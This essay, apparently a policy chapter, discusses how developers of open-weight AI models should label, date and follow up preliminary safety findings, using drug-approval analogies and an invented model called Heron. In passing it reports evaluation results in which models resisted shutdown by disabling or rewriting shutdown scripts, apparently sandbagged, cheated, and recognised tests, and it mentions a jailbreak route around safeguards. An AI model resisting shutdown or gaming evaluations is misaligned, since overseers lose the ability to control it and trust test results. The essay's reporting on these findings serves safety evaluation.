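Patients mostly rely on their doctors to explain a drug. In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists, 39% of those they could reach. To reduce the temptation to give flattering answers, they asked a random half of the doctors about their own conversations and the rest about those of an average doctor in their specialty.

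| What the doctor usually tells the patient about a new product | Asked about themselves | Asked about the average doctor |
|---|---|---|
| It received expedited approval | 53% | 41% |
| Its approval relied on a surrogate measure | 50% | 32% |
| Its approval relied on a single-arm trial compared with past patients | 35% | 16% |
| The FDA requires a further study of it | 52% | 31% |

The left-hand figures are probably too high, because people tend to describe their own conduct generously, but the right-hand figures are only people's guesses about their colleagues. Dhruva and colleagues recorded no conversations.

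After reading a short explanation of accelerated approval, 96% of the doctors thought patients should definitely or probably be told when nobody knows whether a drug approved this way improves a clinical outcome. Yet 32% of the doctors asked about their own practice did not consider a surrogate measure relevant to the conversation, and another 18% said they did not have the information. Of all the doctors, 70% generally told patients that new products are usually advances on older ones.

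Neither study tested the wording of a label, and researchers have hardly begun to test AI safety labels on readers, but the results still give developers reason to be careful. The word "preliminary" may mean as little to an outside reader as "accelerated approval" did to these patients. Like a doctor, a business that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights may never pass the caveats on to its users. Engineers who read model cards may understand statistics better than patients do, but nobody should assume they will know what a tester left out.

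### How AI companies and testers label findings now

METR called its June 2025 work on the DeepSeek and Qwen models "preliminary" because, among other reasons, the elicitation was short and the models may have underperformed deliberately. It also reported how much text each model could generate in a run, which was up to 8 million tokens for DeepSeek's two R1 models and 2 million for the others. METR expected a higher limit to make little difference except for one Qwen model, which it could not run for longer because the connection was unreliable. It published its settings, its data and the number of times each model tried to cheat.

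A specialist can learn a lot from that list, but METR gave no date for a final version and did not explain what further work would make the preliminary finding firm.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 and described the step as precautionary and provisional. The protections were those of ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels in its safety policy, which called for tighter security and stronger barriers against help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule that out. It left itself room to relax them after further tests. It then released later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, under the same standard.

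So the provisional step became the normal one, which did little harm because it erred towards caution. A reassuring label left in place as long is more dangerous. The case also shows that when a label refers to a company's own safety levels, the company can change the label's meaning by redefining them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies, recommends that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0 of its policy. A label that gives a safety level should therefore also give the policy version that defines it.

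DeepSeek has promised that its model cards will summarize results and give the reasons for release. According to 程, each card will also confirm that the company evaluated the model under its risk policy, name the risk areas covered, identify the version and list known limitations. This is more than many developers offer, but 程's list of required contents omits the time spent on testing, a review date and the events that would make DeepSeek reconsider.

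Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned before announcing the policy, is a good example of how to disclose who paid for an evaluation. It states that the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. It names the exact model version tested and the four models used for comparison, and gives results with and without the extra guardrails. Concordia AI also warns that low dangerous capability does not necessarily mean low risk. The model scored below the best open-weight models in all five risk areas, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to it.

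People can easily quote a figure like the 40% for rewriting shutdown scripts without its caveats. Concordia AI also found that the model often recognised some well-known tests, including one on resisting shutdown, as tests, and advised care in interpreting those results. Anyone who quotes the 40% should include that warning.

The assessment came out in late November. The weights had been on Hugging Face since August 13, according to NVIDIA's model page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). People who downloaded the model in the first 15 weeks had to make their decisions without the assessment.

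### Reporting standards

Several groups have tried to standardise what testers report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist and a three-page template for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. Under the checklist, developers should report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should also explain which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they decided this in advance.

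Two of the items are particularly relevant to rushed tests. Developers should disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. Readers can judge the conclusion much better if they know that a team had one day to interpret ten days of testing, or that two of its five reviewers objected.

Some details could help someone misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the model report. They also caution that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could fill in every field and still have run a poor test.

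*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found useful details in each that the other two left out. Companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another.

The more recent *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a broader checklist. It recommends reporting confidence intervals or worst-case bounds and explaining how a score relates to real-world harm. It also recommends that developers record the version of everything used in scoring, including any AI model used as a judge, and acknowledge that a model's score does not establish the safety of a whole product.

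*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), adds conflicts of interest to the minimum information evaluators should share. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, because a model that gets 87 of 100 questions right may be no better than one that gets 83.

Readers also need to know who chose the tests, and when. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, fixed its set of benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's own report showed the model competing with leading American ones, but CAISI found weaker results on some tests that were not in that report, including tests of reasoning, software engineering and hacking. A developer advertising a model's abilities has a reason to report the tests on which the model does well. One that wants to show that a model is safe has the opposite incentive, and could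 choose dangerous tasks that the model happens to be bad at.

### A label for an invented release

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model called Heron 1.0 on March 1, 2027, after ten working days of testing. Hacking is the most worrying area. The strongest open-weight model already available is Kestrel 3. The table compares a useful label for the hacking result with a misleading one.

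| Field | Useful label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In ten working days, we did not get Heron 1.0 to complete an attack on a simulated company network, but better testing might. | Extensive testing found no evidence that Heron can complete a cyberattack. |
| Exact version | Heron 1.0, released March 1, 2027. The file's digital fingerprint is on the download page. | Heron |
| Configuration tested | No server filters. We tested the unchanged weights, a version that complies with harmful requests, and a version we trained to hack. All had a browser and a command line. | Tested under realistic conditions |
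| Time and effort | Six people for ten days. Each version made 300 attempts of up to an hour. We spent two days improving the tools. | Hundreds of test runs |
| Comparison model | Kestrel 3, on the same tasks with the same tools. It broke into a first computer in 30% of attempts, as did our hacking-trained Heron. Heron's true rate could be 11 points higher. We did not retrain Kestrel 3. | In line with other leading open models |
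| Upper bound on the failure rate | The hacking-trained version completed no attacks in 300 attempts. Its true success rate on tasks like these could be as high as 3%. | 0% success rate |
| Not tested | Attacks lasting more than an hour, networks with active defenders, and training that costs more than $50,000. | (Left out) |
| Who paid | We did. An outside group repeated 12 of the 60 tasks for a fixed fee and published its results without our approval. | Confirmed by outside experts |
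| Review date | June 1, 2027. If we have not renewed this finding by then, treat it as expired. | Preliminary results |
| What would reopen it | Anyone completes one of our tasks with Heron or a modified version, new tools raise its break-in rate by 10 points, someone uses it in a real attack, or we find a fault in our tests. | We will continue to monitor safety |

Every entry in the right-hand column could be true, but each is misleading because it leaves out the conditions, and readers may assume better ones. For example, "Confirmed by outside experts" suggests that the experts checked everything, when they repeated only a fifth of the tasks.

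The 300 attempts were five tries at each of 60 tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between tries at the same task, they give about as much information as 100 independent attempts, so the bound is 3% rather than 1%. A developer that reports 1% without checking for repeated tasks will make its finding look three times as precise as it is. The 11-point margin in the comparison uses the same adjustment.

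The label should also appear where people will see it. Following the FDA's practice, the developer would put the claim, the list of what it did not test and the review date under the model's name on the download page, and include the full table in the model card. Each risk area needs its own label, because ten days of testing may support a firm conclusion about one area and almost no conclusion about another.

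### Setting the review date

No standard method exists for choosing a review date, but the pace of progress gives a rough guide. Take AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If a developer wants to look again before that length has grown by half, it should do so after

4.7 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 2.7 months

That is why Heron's label lists three months. If the length doubled only every eight months, the same rule would give 4.7 months.

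Three months is a cautious choice for hacking, because AISI's figure describes new models, and a single set of weights should improve more slowly. A comparison with the strongest public model may need review as soon as a competitor releases a new model, so the developer should list such events on the label as well as a date.

Renewing a label can take just a few days. If Heron's developer can run 50 attempts at once, it could repeat 60 of its earlier attempts with the latest tools in about two hours, then spend a day or two reading the transcripts. The renewed label should describe this work so that readers can tell whether the developer tested the model again or only changed the date.

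### When "preliminary" becomes permanent

Calling a finding "preliminary" implies that a firmer one will follow, but a developer has little reason to produce it once the model is out and the team has moved on to the next one. Drug companies have left required studies unfinished for years even though the FDA can withdraw approval of their drugs, and an AI developer faces no such penalty for never returning to its finding.

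Readers take an old finding as current until somebody corrects it, unless it has an expiry date. After June 1, they will know that nobody has renewed the claim about Heron, even if the developer has gone out of business. METR (2025) published a template safety framework whose section on updating model reports would be a natural place to commit to such dates.

An expiry date does not ensure that anyone rechecks the finding, and copies of the weights remain available after the label expires. Developers could also renew their labels without rechecking anything. Outside pressure would help. A site such as Hugging Face could mark expired findings on its download pages, and business customers could refuse to build on a model without a current label. A developer could also commit to releasing its next model only if the labels on its earlier models are up to date.

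If later work overturns the finding, the developer should leave the old claim visible, with the date and reason for its withdrawal. Deleting it would leave anyone who relied on it with no way to learn that it was wrong. This follows the FDA's reasoning about withdrawn uses of a drug, which doctors may still have in mind.

### When "no evidence" is read as "safe"

"We found no evidence that the model can do this" is accurate whether the testers searched thoroughly or not at all. Readers who aren't told which tend to assume something reassuring, as the patients did with "approved". Wang and colleagues argue that missing information about uncertainty gives doctors a false sense of certainty about drugs.

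A developer can fix this by stating the testing effort in the same sentence as the result, as in Heron's claim, and by naming the conclusion that the test does not support. The developer could add, for instance, "We have not established that Heron is safe to release." Few companies will want to print that on a download page, but a company that finds it too damaging to print should ask whether its evidence was good enough for the release.

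Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with mock drug advertisements. When the advertisements prominently showed figures for severe side effects, people saw the drug as riskier and were less likely to want to ask a doctor about it. They also thought it worked less well, although the figures covered only side effects. A prominent 3% on an AI label could similarly make readers worry too much about one risk or overlook untested risks, which have no number.

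Longer labels also get less attention, and Wang and colleagues point out that text can look simple and still fail to convey the important point. Developers could test whether a label conveys that point by randomly showing readers one of two versions and asking whether the result means that the model cannot carry out an attack. About 170 readers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% correct answers. An online survey of that size takes days, and developers could run it on a draft template long before they have a model to release.

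A label will not deter someone who wants a dangerous model, even if they understand it. If the list of what the developer did not test includes "attacks lasting more than an hour", that person may take it as a suggestion. Developers should describe such gaps in general terms and give the sensitive details to an outside body, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend.

### When the label stays behind

People often get a model from somewhere other than its developer. On its page for the DeepSeek model, NVIDIA says that it did not develop the model and links to DeepSeek's own model card. A link is better than a copy because readers who open it will see any correction DeepSeek makes. But some readers may not click it, and NVIDIA describes the model on its own page as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use". That phrase refers to what the terms allow, but a hurried reader could take it as a verdict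 on safety.

A caveat reaches fewer people each time a model changes hands. Suppose one company adapts a developer's model and another uses the adapted model to build a product for the public. If each of these two companies passes on a caveat half the time, as doctors say they do with surrogate measures, a quarter of users will hear it. If each passes it on 32% of the time, as doctors estimated their colleagues do, about a tenth will.

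When people modify published weights to make a derivative model, omitting the original label leaves users uninformed, but copying it may give them false information. If someone trains Heron on a large collection of attack code, the original finding does not apply to the new model, even though that model may still have "Heron" in its name and the old model card on its page.

The digital fingerprint on the label helps with this, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. A download site could automatically compare the label's fingerprint with that of the uploaded weights and show the finding only if they match. Otherwise, it could show a line such as "The developer of this version has not reported any safety tests." Compressed copies would not match either, even when they behave almost identically to the original, so their makers would have to repeat a few tests or do without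 the label.

A developer could also use its licence to require anyone who publishes a modified version to link to the original label and describe their changes. The widely used MIT licence requires only that people keep the copyright and licence notice. A stricter condition would probably influence companies with a reputation to protect but have little effect on an anonymous account that removes a model's refusals and posts the result. Somebody has to find and test those versions to learn what they can do.

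## Following up after the weights are public

A developer cannot recall published weights, but it can keep testing the model and act on what it finds.

### Withdrawing a hosted model and a published one

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

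The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It argued that recalling every model on such grounds would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. Whether or not the withdrawal was justified, it took effect at once, and Anthropic could fix the model before anyone used it again.

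In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then deleted them a few hours later because the team had missed a required test for toxicity (abusive or hateful output). Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Windows Report also found a download link on the WizardLM project's own chat server (*Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*).

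Hosting companies also kept the model available. OctoAI, which had just started serving it when Microsoft pulled it, published its own *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. In April 2026, two years after the deletion, DeepInfra's *WizardLM-2-7B* page still offered the smaller version under Microsoft's name.

Microsoft acted within hours of releasing WizardLM-2, far sooner than any follow-up study could report, but still too late to stop people from copying the weights. The case isn't evidence about harm, because nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

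### Retesting the released file

Publishing the weights helps people check a developer's claims, because the developer can't alter or withdraw downloaded copies. Researchers with a copy can repeat a test years later with better tools, confident that the model is the same. By contrast, a researcher could not have repeated a test of Fable 5 in late June 2026.

Outsiders have tested DeepSeek's models several times. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI evaluated it the same month and placed it about eight months behind the leading models. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI found the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

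Testers don't need the developer's help. In October 2026 the Chinese group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without any funding, free computing or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was near. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A business can use that result immediately by adding the instruction. Fangcun AI also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

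Fangcun AI ran its tests through DeepSeek's public API. DeepSeek can change the filters on its service, or the model behind it, at any time, so the results may not hold for long. Testing a downloaded copy avoids this problem, but V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and few outside groups can afford to run a model that large, let alone retrain it.

Some developers also make testing legally risky. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 survey of the field by Casper, O'Brien and 20 co-authors, found that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer legal protection to researchers who test safeguards in good faith. Some prohibit such tests in their terms or put technical obstacles in the way.

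### Tracing derivative models

Tests of the original model do not show how modified versions behave. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An investigator who finds a suspicious model has two main ways to find out which original it came from.

A developer can build a watermark, which is a hidden signal, into the weights before release. It has to be in the weights because users can switch off a watermark that the software adds while generating text. But common changes, such as compressing a model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another, can make current watermarks undetectable.

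Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other, and it needs no preparation by the developer. Each comparison takes little compute, but comparing every model on a site with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n models. For 3,000 models that is about 4.5 million comparisons, and a large site may receive thousands of new models a day.

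A download site could reduce the work by checking new uploads only against the original models it is most concerned about. If it received 2,000 models a day and checked each against 20 originals, it would make 40,000 comparisons a day. It would still need a very accurate method, because a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 40 false alarms a day.

Existing heritage inference methods mostly assume that a model has one parent, so they work poorly on merged models. They also work poorly on distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers without copying any of its weights. The methods also assume that nobody is deliberately disguising a model's origin.

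The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a careful criminal can evade it. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to build them in. Even then, a site can check only the models people upload, not those on a criminal's own computer. For those copies, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that companies look at how people abuse comparable hosted models and infer what others are probably doing with downloaded ones.

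### Delisting and replacing a model

Removing a model from a download site slows its spread, as the takedowns described earlier did, but sites struggle to identify every model that breaks their rules. They also enforce the rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face had deleted several models that produced songs in Xi's voice while still hosting similar models of Joe Biden's voice.

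Sites could automatically block exact copies of a delisted file by checking its digital fingerprint. To catch modified copies, they would need the heritage methods above or a report from a person. The *Framework* adds that an original model's usage restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a derivative.

The developer can also try to replace the old model by publishing a safer version that people prefer. DeepSeek's August release of V4 Pro (0813) supersedes the April preview, and Concordia AI found the August release substantially safer. Businesses have good reason to switch if the new version is also more useful, but someone who wants to misuse the model has reason to keep the old one, especially if the new one refuses more.

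A safer successor may also be more capable. If people strip out its safeguards, it could be more dangerous than the model it replaced. The developer therefore has to test the successor as thoroughly as any other release, even when rushing to replace a faulty model.

### Warnings and incident reports

A developer that finds a danger after publication can warn the people who would have to defend against it. Suppose a follow-up test shows that a published model is unusually good at breaking into a common brand of router. The developer can tell the manufacturer, which can fix the flaw the model exploits before most criminals learn about it. A public warning would reach more defenders but would also tell criminals which model to download, so it makes sense to warn the manufacturer privately first.

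Warnings work best when somebody can fix the problem quickly. A software company may be able to patch a flaw within days. The *Framework* points to slower defences against biological misuse, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to check customers' orders. It recommends that developers turn to such society-wide responses if they conclude after publication that a model's risk is unacceptable, because they can no longer control the model.

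Incident reports pass information from people who see harm to those who can act on it. In the European Union, the developer's duty to report serious incidents continues after it publishes the weights. According to the *Framework*, a company that modifies a model can become subject to a provider's duties if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

But a developer can't report an incident it never hears about. A hosting company might spot an attack in its own logs, while the developer of a published model usually depends on victims, security firms or journalists to report it. According to 程, DeepSeek has promised to follow public reports and research about its released models and to take reports through a published contact address. That is a sensible minimum, but someone attacked with a modified copy may not know which company's model was used.

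Reports would be more useful if they included the model file's fingerprint, the tools used with the model and any sign of modification. With those details, a developer could tell whether it had missed a dangerous ability in its own model or somebody else had added it. The law does not yet settle who is responsible in the second case.

### Concordia AI's follow-up of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published its assessment of V4-Pro-0813 on November 25, 2026, about 15 weeks after the weights became public. The testers ran standard benchmarks and tried to break the safeguards. They also checked whether the model had seen the test questions in training, and read the logs to look for refusals and cheating.

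They compared the model with its April predecessor, the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives Concordia AI's main finding in each risk area.

| Risk area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory problems and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
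| Chemistry | Knows a great deal, but does worse than the best models tested on advanced reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes more obvious attempts than its predecessor, and declines harmful persuasion more often, though still less often than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, filters raised its safety scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. The gain was largest in biology. With filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

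Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) pointed out that companies running the model on their own servers to keep control of their data need to add filters and test them, because the reassuring scores are for a service they are not using.

The assessment is less informative about deliberate misuse. The testers sent requests to the model through an API and studied the answers, so they did not measure what it could do after retraining. Concordia AI's own *Framework*, written with the Chinese company Z.AI, calls tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions a necessary step before any open-weight release. The assessment therefore leaves open the question that matters most once anyone can retrain the model. (Z.AI also makes GLM 5.3, one of the comparison models, which is a connection readers should know about.)

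In the terms used for drugs, this was a broader and more independent round of surrogate measures, not a confirmatory study of harm, which could not have been done in the time available.

No source reports that the findings led DeepSeek to change the model or restrict downloads, and Stan reports that the company did not respond to a newspaper's request for comment. Eight days after the assessment, DeepSeek published its release policy, which requires tests without filters before it publishes certain models. 程 describes the assessment and the policy as part of a series of recent safety measures but does not report that one caused the other. The policy is 12 pages long and backed by an ethics committee, so it was probably in preparation before the findings came out.

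### Designing a confirmatory study

Concordia AI's work shows that a developer can pay for a credible follow-up without controlling it. A stronger study would also begin before release, and the developer would commit to acting on the result. The FDA can now require a drug company's confirmatory study to be underway when the drug is approved, and an AI developer could adopt the same rule.

The ten-day tests of Heron 1.0, an invented model, included no active defenders and no retraining that cost more than $50,000. A confirmatory study should include both and more closely resemble real attacks. The table shows what the developer could settle before publishing the weights on March 1, 2027.

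| Part of the study | What the developer settles before release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Heron help people break into a defended network more than Kestrel 3 does? | Kestrel 3 is what they could already download. |
| Models | Outside testers spend $500,000 retraining each model for hacking, in the same way. | Retraining only Heron would make the comparison unfair. |
| Method | The testers randomly give 232 people with security training one model or the other, and two days to attack. | Random assignment keeps the more skilled people from ending up with one model. |
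| Funding | An outside body holds the whole budget. | The developer cannot stop paying if early results look bad. |
| Work already begun | The network is ready and the first 20 people have taken part. | Problems with the set-up come to light while the weights are still private. |
| Publication | The testers publish the results without the developer's approval. | The developer cannot bury a bad result. |
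| Deadline | May 25, 2027 | This is a week before Heron's label expires. |

The number of participants depends on how large an advantage the study has to rule out. Suppose 30% of people succeed with either model. With 116 people in each group, the study has an 80% chance of ruling out, at 95% confidence, an increase of 15 percentage points or more in the success rate with Heron. Ruling out a 5-point increase would take about nine times as many people. If the testers can supervise 20 people at once, testing all 232 would take 12 two-day sessions, or about five working weeks.

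Participants would have to work on the testers' computers, because anyone assigned to Kestrel 3 could otherwise download Heron at home. The simulated network also needs to be cut off from the internet, so that no participant or model can attack a real company by mistake. The retrained models should never leave the testers' servers.

The developer then has to say how it will respond to each result. Since it can't withdraw Heron, its response has to involve something it still controls.

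| Result by the deadline | Next model's weights | Hosted version of Heron | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study rules out a 15-point advantage | Normal testing | No change | No special warning |
| The study cannot rule it out | Stay private until the developer has added the longer test to its release tests and the model has passed | New filters against the methods that worked | Testers privately tell the makers of affected software what worked |
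| No result | Stay private until the study is out | No change | The outside body spends part of the remaining budget on security for hospitals and similar targets |

In the second row, an uncertain result is a reason for caution, because a developer that had to act only on clear proof of danger could avoid acting by running a study too small to provide it. In the third row, delay is harmful, so testers who find something alarming before the deadline should warn defenders straight away and not wait for the final analysis.

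These consequences differ in strength. Holding back the next model prevents new harm and hurts the developer commercially, which gives it a reason to finish the study. New filters protect only people who use the hosted version, and anyone they block can switch to the downloaded weights. Warnings help only if somebody acts on them.

A developer could also break its promise, since no regulator would enforce it. A contract with the outside body that holds the money would bind the developer more firmly than a blog post. A company that publishes one model and then closes would escape the penalty on its next release, but the outside body would already hold the money.

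### Is a study worthwhile without a recall?

A study that ends after the weights are published can still be useful because people can act on the result, even though the weights will stay public whatever it finds. Some of the harm from a dangerous model may still lie ahead, and the developer may have other models to release.

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of what the study could be worth. After a clean rushed test, there was a 3.4% chance that the model was dangerous, and a dangerous release cost 200. Suppose the harm arrives evenly over a year. A study that ends after three months catches half of the dangerous models, and warnings then prevent a fifth of the harm still to come. Three-quarters of the harm, or 150, lies ahead, so each dangerous model caught saves 30. The average saving per release is

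0.034 × 0.5 × 30 ≈ 0.5

A safe release was worth 10 in that example, so the study would be worth running if it cost less than about a twentieth of that. If the study took nine months, only 50 of the harm would be left, and the average saving would fall to 0.17. A follow-up study that can't lead to a recall therefore has to be fast.

The study may be worth more to later releases than to this one. In the same example, publishing a model after a clean result was worth 2.9 on average with the rushed test and 6.4 with the thorough one. If there is a one-in-five chance that the study leads the developer to use the thorough test next time, the study adds about 0.7 for the next release alone.

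Such confirmatory studies would also begin to fill the gap in evidence about what test scores mean, because each would pair a benchmark score from before release with a more realistic result from afterwards. A single pair is nearly useless, but a few dozen from different developers might show which short tests are worth running.

The sceptic's better argument is that a developer might publish a doubtful model earlier because a follow-up study is planned, and that users might take the announcement of the study as reassurance. A later study can't make up for a test the developer should have run before publishing the weights, so it should never be a reason to lower the standard for release.

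A published study could also help people misuse the model, for example by showing which kind of retraining works. The testers can share such details only with a government institute and the affected companies, as with sensitive details on a label. That would make the study harder for others to check, but the institute could repeat part of it.

### What monitoring still lacks

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern what happens after publication. The most basic of these is that nobody has a practical way to test the thousands of modified models on a large download site. Testing how each would respond to further retraining takes even more work.

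Testers also have no standard set of modifications to try. Research has concentrated on fine-tuning, but people can also merge models, remove parts of them, compress them or directly alter their internal signals. A safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail under another, so two follow-up studies could reach different conclusions about the same weights only because they modified them differently.

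A third gap concerns trust between companies that build on each other's models. A cryptographic record called proof of training would let a developer show how it trained a model, for example that it left out certain data, and a business could check that claim without seeing the data. Producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power, and existing methods can verify only simple facts about the training.

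Developers also report little about the methods that do exist. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, each from a different organisation.

| Safety measure | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing maliciously modified versions | 1 (gpt-oss) |
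| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model or its derivatives | 0 |

The survey may have missed methods that developers used but didn't mention, and it stopped in October 2025. Practice has improved a little since then. Thinking Machines reported tests of fine-tuned versions of Inkling, and Z.AI released GLM 5.3 in stages. According to the *Framework*, vetted security partners tried the model first, a hosted version followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

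Casper and colleagues see weak incentives as part of the problem. When a company pays for better tracing, much of the benefit goes to other people, and any method will fail against somebody who tries hard enough. They argue for shared research and open reporting of methods and results. Download sites and governments could help by paying for tools that every developer can use.

Some of this work has to happen before release. A developer can commission new tests or set up a reporting address at any time, but it cannot add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.
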